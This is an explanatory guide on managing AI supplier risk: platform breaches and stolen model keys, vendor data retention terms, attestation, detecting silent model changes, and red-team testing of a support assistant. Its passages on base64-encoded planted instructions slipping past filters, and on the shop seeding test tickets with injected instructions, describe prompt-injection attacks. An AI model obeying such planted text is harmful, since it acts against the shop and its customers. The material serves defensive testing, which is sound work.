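Fireworks was one of many AI platforms to disclose an incident. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine that did so in October, including Lightning AI, Railway and Warp, and three more added in early November. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds WorkOS. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability or shared component behind the incidents. The public reports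 all describe attackers searching for stored settings that contained keys, especially keys to AI models.

Read and McCarthy, who work at Wiz, also traced two companies' stolen model keys to one of these platform breaches. Someone on a home internet connection tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. For the next few days the thieves only checked that the keys still worked. After four days, they used one key to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours.

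The timing helps decide how long a key should last. A key that expired after an hour might have passed the first test, but it would have been useless by the fourth day. Replacing a permanent key within three days would also have worked, if the platform had announced its breach in time. An hour is much too long for a key to stored files, because a thief can copy a great deal in 30 minutes. Short-lived keys require a program that issues new ones, and the supplier's work stops whenever that program fails.

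A network limit allowing requests only from the platform's own machines, which normally made them, would have blocked even the first test. Narrower permissions would have made the key less attractive. About three quarters of the successful requests went to Opus, Anthropic's expensive family of models. If the platform needed only a small, cheap model, the key should have permitted only that model, and the only extra work would be updating the permission when the platform's needs changed.

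### Losses that customers could not have prevented

Customers could not have prevented some of the losses at Fireworks. A supplier needs billing records to charge for its service, and the stolen ones included addresses, invoices and account balances. A customer can do little to limit these records beyond giving a general company address instead of an employee's name. Fireworks does not store card numbers, which protected every customer without any effort from them.

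Customers also couldn't secure the cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and most had probably never heard of it. Only Fireworks could keep customer data out of reach of those machines, by separating its development work from the systems that hold customers' files.

Encrypting the files in a shared bucket wouldn't have helped much either, because a supplier has to decrypt a file to process it. An intruder who controls the supplier's machines can read whatever those machines are processing. Customers can limit how much data they send, but Fireworks can't classify a chat without receiving it in some readable form.

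Notion also depended on Fireworks to find out what attackers had taken. It couldn't have given its customers the right answer on 2 November, because Fireworks had not yet told Notion that their data might be involved.

### Reducing what the shop's suppliers hold

The shop can now use its inventory to identify which data and permissions each supplier could do without. The changes below are small enough for its engineers to make without renegotiating a contract, although the help-desk company has to supply its list of network addresses.

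| Supplier | What it holds now | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing service | Full text of every conversation | Mask card numbers, email addresses and home addresses before sending; delete after 14 days | Engineers look up older conversations in the shop's own log |
| Help-desk product | A token that opens any customer's orders | Issue a token that shows only order status, works only from the help desk's addresses and expires after 90 days | A few days' programming, and someone has to renew the token |
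| Hosted model | The full customer record, sent with each message | Send only the first name and open orders; fetch anything else through the lookup tool | A slightly slower answer to some questions |
| Managed search index | Old tickets with names and addresses | Mask personal details; remove tickets older than two years | One rebuild of the index; old solutions to rare problems disappear |
| Meeting-notes app | Access to one employee's mail and calendar | Withdraw the permission to read mail | The employee sends out notes by hand |

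The tracing service offers the largest reduction in the data suppliers hold. If the shop never deletes any conversations, the service holds about 7.3 million after a year. With a 14-day retention limit, it would hold 280,000, about 4% as many. Engineers mostly use the service to find recent faults, and the shop's own log covers the previous 90 days.

Masking needs testing because a setting can miss some of the text. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a fault in LangSmith, a service for tracing AI applications. LangSmith's software has a setting that hides a model's output, but in older versions it did not hide answers that the model sent piece by piece, so their full text reached the service. The shop's assistant also displays its answers word by word, so the shop should mask the text in its own code. To test this, an engineer can have the assistant repeat a made-up card number in a test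 conversation, then search for that number in the tracing service.

An intruder inside the help-desk company could still use the help desk's new token, because their requests would come from the permitted network addresses. But they would see only that a parcel is late, not where the customer lives. Support staff who need a customer's address would have to open the order system with their own accounts. If they do this 200 times a day, at 30 seconds each, the shop pays for about an hour and 40 minutes of work a day, so it may decide that staff need to see the delivery town in the help desk.

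If the shop hires another company to analyse its sales, the shop can remove names and addresses from the files and share them through signed links that expire, without giving the company a role in its AWS account. An analyst who wants to know which products sell together needs a number that links orders by the same customer, but not the customer's identity. The shop should generate those numbers at random, because anyone with a list of email addresses could recreate numbers computed from the addresses.

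The shop can also plant a fake key among its old tickets. The key gives no access, but any attempt to use it sends an alert. The thieves in Read and McCarthy's cases tested stolen keys within half an hour, so the shop might learn of a break-in at its search supplier weeks before the supplier notifies it. A thief who wants only addresses and never tries the key won't trigger the alert.

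## Checking promises about storage, location and processing

No matter how much data the shop masks or deletes, it still sends the model's maker part of every conversation. The shop has the maker's promises about how long it will keep that text, where it will store it and who may read it, but can't inspect the maker's machines to check them. Notion learned only after a break-in that Fireworks had kept its data.

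### What zero data retention leaves out

Under zero data retention, a supplier promises not to store prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI distinguishes between abuse monitoring logs and application state. The logs can contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Application state is whatever a feature has to store to work, such as an uploaded file. If OpenAI approves a customer for zero data retention, it leaves that customer's text out of the logs, but features that need stored data still store it.

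Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* list similar exceptions.

| Stored data | Current terms |
|---|---|
| Saved conversations | OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them; Google Cloud's Interactions API saves them unless the request turns this off |
| Uploaded files | OpenAI and Anthropic keep them until the customer deletes them or they expire |
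| Batches of requests | Anthropic keeps them for 29 days, OpenAI until the customer deletes them |
| Code run on the supplier's servers | Anthropic keeps the data for up to 30 days |
| Caches | OpenAI and Google Cloud keep them for up to 24 hours |
| Web and map searches | Google Cloud keeps search queries for up to 3 days and map requests for 30 |
| Text flagged as possible misuse | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years |
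| Images of suspected child abuse | OpenAI keeps them for manual review |

A cache saves the model's intermediate calculations so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same standing instructions in every conversation. Google turns caching on by default, and for some models it writes part of the cache to disk. A customer that wants nothing on disk can switch that off for a single project, or ask its Google account team to do so for the whole organisation.

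An engineer can unknowingly use features that a data retention arrangement doesn't cover. Suppose the shop has zero data retention with Anthropic, and someone submits 50,000 old tickets as a batch to sort them by topic. The API accepts the batch, and Anthropic keeps the tickets for 29 days. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, the API rejects such requests, so automatic blocking is possible. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool filter results by running code, and zero retention doesn't cover code execution, so changing a version number in the assistant's program can leave its searches uncovered. The website where engineers try out prompts isn't covered either.

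The assistant itself can stay within the promise fairly easily. Its program stores each conversation and sends the relevant part with every request, so the supplier doesn't need to store conversations. The module that calls the model can reject every other kind of request.

### The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI

OpenAI's terms allow it to keep logs longer if the law requires it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output data it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, and data that privacy laws might have required it to delete. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had sought the order because the chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles.

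The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers except those with zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were also exempt. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

If the shop had been an ordinary API customer in June 2025, it would have expected its customers' conversations to be deleted within 30 days, but OpenAI would have kept them for months without breaking its contract. A court can also make a company hand over what it stores. In January 2026, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

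According to an introduction to the OpenPCC privacy standard on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, only data that nobody stores is safe from a subpoena. The exemptions in this case partly support that claim, but they came from the terms of one order, and another court might set different exemptions.

### Models with compulsory retention

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six so far: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which any business can buy, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use.

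Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are detectable only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, and a filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic's staff can read stored text only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records every access.

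The reasoning is sound, but it leaves customers with a risk. At 20,000 conversations a day, Anthropic would always hold about 600,000 of the shop's conversations, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the text stays on machines that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that would let a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and have its own staff review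 the alerts. Until that system is ready, some customers may use Fable with zero retention, though Anthropic can withdraw the offer.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep their text in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot access. If it is investigating a severe risk, it may instead keep flagged text and let staff read it.

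Both schemes suit a bank better than a small shop, which would need someone to run the storage and handle the alerts. A model without compulsory retention is usually enough for a support assistant.

### The terms of five suppliers

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains when Google logs prompts, and AWS's *Data retention* does the same for Bedrock, its hosted-model service. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which excludes human review, but warns that this may make abuse detection less accurate.

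| Supplier | Without a special arrangement | Route to zero retention | Compulsory retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs requests for up to 30 days | Apply to OpenAI | No model by name, but OpenAI can impose it |
| Anthropic | Terms unclear; assume 30 days | Apply to Anthropic | Fable and Mythos, 30 days |
| Google Cloud, for its own models | May log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Negotiated master agreement, caching off, no features that store data | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), up to 30 days |
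| AWS | Depends on the model | Set the retention mode to "none" | Fable, up to 30 days |
| Microsoft | Abuse monitoring, with possible human review | Apply for modified monitoring and avoid features that store data | Fable, under Anthropic's rule |

Anthropic's entry is unclear. The company says it doesn't keep conversations by default, except with the models above, but its settings page lists 30-day retention as "standard". A customer without a signed arrangement should plan for 30 days. Even when a customer has one, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check whether a request is harmful.

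### The same model from its maker and from a cloud company

A customer can buy Claude Fable in several ways, and the company that ends up holding its text differs.

| Where the customer buys Fable | Who holds the text | Does Anthropic receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, or "Claude Platform on AWS" | Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, whose staff may review it | No |
| Google Cloud, in the version Google manages | Google | The companies' statements conflict |
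| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as data processor | Yes |

AWS appears in two rows of the table, so knowing that a company buys Claude through AWS isn't enough to tell who holds the data. Google Cloud tells customers they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. One of the two companies' pages may be out of date. A customer that cares where its data is held should get a written answer from both.

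Logging of requests to OpenAI's models differs just as much between providers. OpenAI keeps logs of all ordinary requests for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the Bedrock requests that its classifiers flag. Google logs every prompt and answer for the GPT models named Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. A customer that can't get OpenAI's approval for zero retention may therefore have less text stored if it uses Bedrock instead of OpenAI directly.

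These terms also change quickly. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS warned that customers' data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". No earlier model on Bedrock had required this, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, argued that without the boundary, Bedrock offered the same thing as Anthropic but with fewer features. By November, AWS itself was keeping the text and sharing none of it with Anthropic. The shop should save a dated copy of the terms it relies on, because the supplier's page may describe a different arrangement six months later.

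### Where suppliers store and process text

A promise to store data in a country doesn't always mean the supplier processes it there. OpenAI lets approved customers store text in the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan, but may process it elsewhere. In the United States and Europe, it offers both local storage and local processing for supported models. Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography, but a "Global" deployment may process prompts outside it. On Bedrock, if a customer lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores any retained text in the region that processed it.

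OpenAI's commitment covers the customer's content but not account details, billing records or usage statistics. The data stolen from Mixpanel was not customer content, so the commitment did not cover it.

The shop can't confirm the location by timing the replies. Light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the machine that replied must be within 500 kilometres. But that machine may only accept the connection and pass the text on to another country.

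### Anthropic models in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A managed service can also start sending text to another company. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, originally ran on OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Microsoft let customers use Anthropic's models for some features, if an administrator agreed. Anthropic processed the text outside Microsoft's managed environments and under its own terms. Microsoft's data protection agreement and its commitments on data location didn't apply.

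On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, which brought the use of Anthropic's models in Microsoft's services under Microsoft's contract and data protection agreement. But Microsoft still excluded the models from the EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe, and from its promises to process data within particular countries. Microsoft switched the models on by default for most business customers, but left them off by default in the EU, the European Free Trade Association countries and the UK.

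The change gave customers better legal protection but was easier to miss. In 2025 an administrator had to make a decision before any text went to Anthropic, whereas in January an American company that ignored the announcement got a new subprocessor anyway. When the help-desk company announces a new subprocessor, the shop should therefore check its settings on the day the change takes effect.

### Settings that a customer can test

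AWS customers can check and restrict data retention themselves rather than relying only on a written promise. A program can query Bedrock for the retention mode that applies to a model, and an administrator can block every mode except "none" across the organisation. If someone then calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock returns an error. The shop can test this by sending Fable a made-up message and confirming that the request fails.

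The setting applies to one region at a time. An unconfigured region falls back to each model's default, so the shop should set the mode in every region it uses and block the rest.

Another test is to send an invented conversation and then try to retrieve it by its response ID. If the API returns it, the supplier has stored it. If the API doesn't return it, the supplier may still have a copy. AWS warns that for some models, text may remain in a safety log that the customer can't retrieve, even when a request turns storage off.

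Customer-controlled storage has the same weakness. The shop could see every file in its own storage, but not whether the supplier had kept another copy.

### How attestation works

With attestation, the customer checks which software will receive its text before sending any. The technique belongs to *confidential computing*, which protects data from the people who run the machine. Designs differ, but for a hosted model it works roughly as follows:

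1. The supplier runs the model on protected hardware. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the cloud company's administrators can't read it. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, needs similar protection.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing its hash, or fingerprint.
3. The customer's program sends a random number. The processor returns a report containing the hash, the random number and a public encryption key that belongs to the protected machine. It signs this report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
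4. The customer's program checks both signatures, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report.
5. If everything matches, the customer's program encrypts the conversation and releases the decryption key in a form that only the protected machine can open.

If someone at the supplier added code that saved conversations, the hash would change and the customer's program would send nothing. This works only if the supplier publishes its software and an independent reviewer reads it and confirms that it doesn't save conversations.

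### Suppliers that offer attestation for hosted models

In 2025 a few small suppliers sold open-weight models this way, including Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, which makes Privatemode. Microsoft began a preview on Azure in 2024 with the speech-recognition model Whisper. Apple has used the approach since 2024 for requests that its phones can't handle themselves, and Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Both systems protect people who use the companies' own products, and the shop couldn't run its assistant on either.

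The retention terms of Anthropic, AWS and Google don't give customers an attestation to check. OpenAI is working on attestation technology. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, argues that it offers stronger guarantees than policy alone and that outsiders can audit them.

*OpenPcc* (2026) examines the privacy claims of existing designs and presents an open-source prototype that attests both an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Both chips are commercially available, so a supplier wouldn't need to design its own, as Apple did.

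To get attestation today, the shop would probably have to move to an open-weight model at a smaller supplier and judge whether that young company can keep the service running.

### What attestation cannot show

In October 2025 academic researchers published several physical attacks on this kind of hardware that use a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, worked against recent Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted a key that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestation reports, which let them forge reports that passed the customer's check. Intel and AMD consider attacks by someone with physical access to the server to be outside the technology's scope.

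A thief on the internet can't carry out such an attack, but a dishonest supplier or data-centre employee might. The customer therefore needs to know that the machine is in a well-guarded building, but a standard attestation doesn't identify the building or even the country.

Attestation also does not show whether the software is sound. LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. If a supplier had run this version on protected hardware, the hash would have matched the published release, and customers' programs would have sent their text to the malicious version.

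Every legitimate update also changes the hash, and Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. If the customer reviews each release, its assistant may stop working until the review is finished. If the customer accepts whatever the supplier publishes, it is trusting the supplier again. *OpenPcc* includes a public log of releases that nobody can alter. This is a partial remedy because the supplier can't give one customer a special version without leaving a record.

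The shop also can't use attestation for the help desk's AI feature. The help-desk company's program sends the tickets to the model, so only that program could check the attestation report.

### Ranking the evidence

This ranking runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest, for the question of what happens to text after the shop sends it.

| Rank | Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
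|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract clause | What the supplier has agreed to do | The supplier may break it without knowing, or a court may override it |
| 2 | Setting that the customer can read | How the supplier's system is configured | It may cover only one region or product |
| 3 | Customer's own test | That the setting changes what the system does | The customer can't see hidden copies |
| 4 | Independent audit report | That an outsider examined the supplier's controls | It covers a past period and selected services |
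| 5 | Attestation | Which software is about to receive the text | The software may be faulty, or the report forged |

The order of the middle rows depends on the case. For example, a simple test of the product the shop uses is better evidence than an audit report that leaves that product out. Attestation doesn't replace the contract, because only a contract obliges the supplier to pay if something goes wrong.

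For its hosted model, the shop can reach the third row in an afternoon by testing with a made-up conversation and checking the settings. Its help-desk contract doesn't mention the AI feature, and the shop has no setting to test. Until the help-desk company provides better evidence, the shop should assume that the feature keeps whatever it reads.

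## Keeping controls valid when the supplier changes the model

The shop tested its standing instructions, filters and tool limits with the model it uses today. The supplier can replace that model or change the software around it while the shop's own code stays the same, and the test results then apply only to the old system.

### Why a control can fail on the next model

Controls written in ordinary code usually keep working when the model changes. For example, a lookup tool can reject any email address except the signed-in customer's, whichever model calls it. Controls that rely on how the model behaves are less dependable.

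Suppose the shop's engineers reworded the standing instructions until the old model stopped promising refunds above $100. A new model may give the same wording less weight when a customer argues. A filter that was adequate for the old model may also fail with the new one. An attacker might write a planted instruction in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If the filter misses the instruction, it does no harm as long as the old model can't decode it, but a more capable model may decode it and obey.

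Permissions can have the same weakness. The shop may have let the assistant change delivery addresses because the old model did so only when customers asked. If no code checks that the customer asked, the permission was safe only because of how the old model behaved.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed in accuracy, formatting and safety behavior over several months. Formatting matters here because the shop's application reads refund requests in a fixed format, and its answer filter looks for card numbers in a certain format.

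### What pinning a version prevents

Many suppliers sell a model under both a general name, such as gpt-4o, and dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Pinning, which means requesting the dated name, protects against only some changes.

| Change | Effect of pinning |
|---|---|
| The supplier retires a version | Delays the change until the shutdown date |
| The general name moves to a new version | Prevents the change |
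| The supplier alters its safety filters or hidden instructions | None |
| The supplier serves a compressed or different model under the same name | None |
| A fault in the supplier's servers damages the answers | None |

OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, but customers can keep using it until the shutdown date. The notice period varies. OpenAI gave six months' notice before removing several image models on 1 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. For chat variants it gives at least three months, and for preview models as little as two weeks, though it can shorten these periods for safety reasons (*OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*). OpenAI can also change its recommended replacement during the notice period. For one of the image models, it first recommended gpt-image-2, then switched to two variants of gpt-image-2.6. Customers that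 had already tested gpt-image-2 had to decide whether to test the new variants too.

A general model name, such as gpt-4o, doesn't necessarily point to the newest version. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists gpt-4o as pointing to the August 2024 version, although OpenAI released another that November. It may also be unclear whether a general name will keep working after a dated version shuts down. A customer asks this in *Clarification needed* about GPT-5 mini, whose pinned version shuts down on 10 December 2026.

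Some cloud companies move customers to a new model before the old one shuts down. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. An automatic upgrade is worse for security than an error, because the assistant keeps issuing refunds with a model that the shop never tested. If an error stopped the assistant, somebody would notice.

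Pinning also doesn't stop the supplier from changing the text it adds to each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

### Anthropic's three serving faults of 2025

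In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the faults in unusual detail.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. After one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so a few people got bad answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing.

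The second fault came from a wrong setting on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

The third involved a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates their code for the chips. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

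Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, and tries changes on a small group of users before releasing them to everyone. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final score barely changes. The results also varied too much from run to run to reveal a small decline. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic announced the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began (*Model output quality*, 2025).

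If the shop had been using Sonnet 4 and each conversation took five requests, 0.8% of its requests would have been 800 a day. The refund limits would still have worked, because they are in the shop's own code. The model might not have followed the shop's standing instructions, and pinning the model version would have made no difference.

How a customer bought the model mattered more. The second and third faults did not affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's clouds. The first fault, misrouting, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

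### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer that can't inspect the supplier's servers can still compare answers. One matching answer proves little, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the customer has to compare many answers from one source with many from another.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal statistical test. In their main experiment they took 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia paragraph, and collected an average of ten continuations of each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the API. They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token. The test statistic is:

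*D = (average matches within the trusted set) + (average matches within the API set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)*

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, a program can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the test indicates a difference.

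In simulations, the test detected a typical compressed or watermarked model 77.4% of the time. Compression here means storing the model's weights with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies. An endpoint is one company's version of one model. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as different from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed, but the company learned of the research only when it became public.

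Different wording doesn't necessarily mean worse work. On a set of programming tasks, the size of *D* explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between endpoints. When the test detects a change, the shop still has to check whether its controls work.

The shop also has no trusted copy of its model, because the maker doesn't publish the weights. It can use the supplier's earlier answers instead, if it saves a set of them on the day it finishes testing its controls.

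### How a supplier can evade the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried several tests for catching a dishonest supplier. Asking the model its name was nearly useless. A hidden instruction could make other models identify themselves as Llama, and even without one, a model's answers didn't reveal whether it was compressed. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its compressed version also scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (78.2% and 77.8%).

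When a supplier mixed models, sending only 20% of requests to the compressed one, the equality test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an honest supplier. A supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send just those to the real model. Customers can make test prompts harder to recognise by writing them to look like ordinary traffic, and the shop has plenty of real tickets to imitate.

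Cai and colleagues conclude that no test based on software alone works reliably against a supplier determined to hide a model change. They see more promise in attestation, which, where the supplier offers it, can prove which model is running. Most suppliers have no reason to evade tests, though, and inexpensive tests are good at catching changes that nobody is trying to hide.

### Cheap checks for unannounced changes

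Before choosing each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. They provide much more information than the chosen token alone, so a test for model changes needs far fewer requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities from one 24-hour period to the next. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the equality test.

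The study monitored 189 endpoints from ten suppliers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 in open-weight models. It found none in OpenAI's 19 monitored endpoints. Most of the suspected changes are unconfirmed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. The method also depends on what each supplier's endpoints support. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the reseller OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models stopped accepting one-token requests there during the study.

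In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its answers alone. They look for prompts to which the model has two equally likely first words. With randomness set to its minimum, the model answers sometimes with one word and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the two words stops appearing. Their daily check sends five such prompts three times each.

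Over 23 days, researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Even a customer that had pinned the exact model name would have received the new model.

The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. Even hourly checks cost an average of only $0.52 per endpoint a year, but most of these endpoints served cheap models. The method fails where the supplier hides the model's reasoning, because the first visible word comes too late.

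A check this small also misses faults that affect few requests. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, there would have been only an 11% chance each day that any of the shop's 15 requests was misrouted (1 − 0.992¹⁵). The prompts are also harmless fragments, so they wouldn't reveal a change to the supplier's safety filters. To detect that, the shop needs some prompts that those filters might block.

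### Tests for customers of resellers

Resellers have more opportunity to substitute a model, and some do. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes one that advertised GPT-5 at the official price but returned answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a test that works on current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. When asked to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, a model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs even between models from the same maker. The auditor first asks five such questions 1,000 times each through the official API and saves the counts. To audit a reseller, the auditor asks it each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance. For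 the four models the researchers priced, collecting the official counts cost between $0.06 and $0.96 per model, and each audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. For those four, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time when the reseller either served the real model or replaced it completely.

The test also raises alarms when the model is the right one but the settings are different. Adding a neutral instruction or changing the output limit sometimes triggered an alarm, and larger changes triggered one every time for GPT-6 Sol. This makes it harder to prove fraud. The shop also wants to know about changed settings, because they can affect its controls, but it has to use identical settings in every check.

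A reseller can also serve the right model with less reasoning than the customer pays for. A customer that tested its instructions at high effort doesn't know how well they work at low effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests resellers by sending the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a lower setting. If the reseller secretly runs both at the lower setting, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The paid setting would then have only a 0.8% chance of winning seven times in a row, so as few as 14 requests can be enough to clear a reseller. The researchers could certify 20 of the 27 models they tried, usually for less than $0.20. Six of the seven resellers they audited failed on at least one model. Some gave less reasoning than requested and others gave more, which raises the bill where the reseller charges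 by the token.

### How many test prompts a new version needs

None of these checks measures whether attacks succeed, so the shop has to attack its own assistant. Its engineers write tickets containing planted instructions, run them through a test copy of the assistant, and count how often the model follows the planted instructions.

Suppose planted instructions got through in 2% of tests on the old version, and the shop wants to notice if the new version lets through 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of tests for each version is approximately:

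*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* is the old rate, 0.02, and *p₂* is the new one, 0.05. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the shop should plan for about 590 tests per version.

With 100 tests per version, the shop would notice the same rise only about one time in five. To detect a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, it would need about 3,800 tests per version.

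If each test uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, 590 tests cost a little over $5 at the September 2026 prices for GPT-6 Sol that Miao and colleagues list. Most of the work is writing the tickets. They need to differ from one another, because running 59 tickets ten times each reveals much less than running 590 separate ones. Some should also be new for each version, since attackers will adapt to the new model while the old tickets reflect its predecessor's weaknesses.

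### Releasing a new version

The shop can handle each change of model in the same way.

1. **Pin the version.** The module that calls the model should accept only approved dated names, and record the name that comes back with each answer. That name is only the supplier's label, so it will reveal a renamed model but not a secretly substituted one.
2. **Retest when notice arrives.** The engineers run the 590 planted tickets on both versions, along with ordinary conversations to see whether the new model refuses honest customers. If they change the instructions to fix a failure, they need fresh tickets for the next round, because a fix fitted to the old ones will look better than it is.
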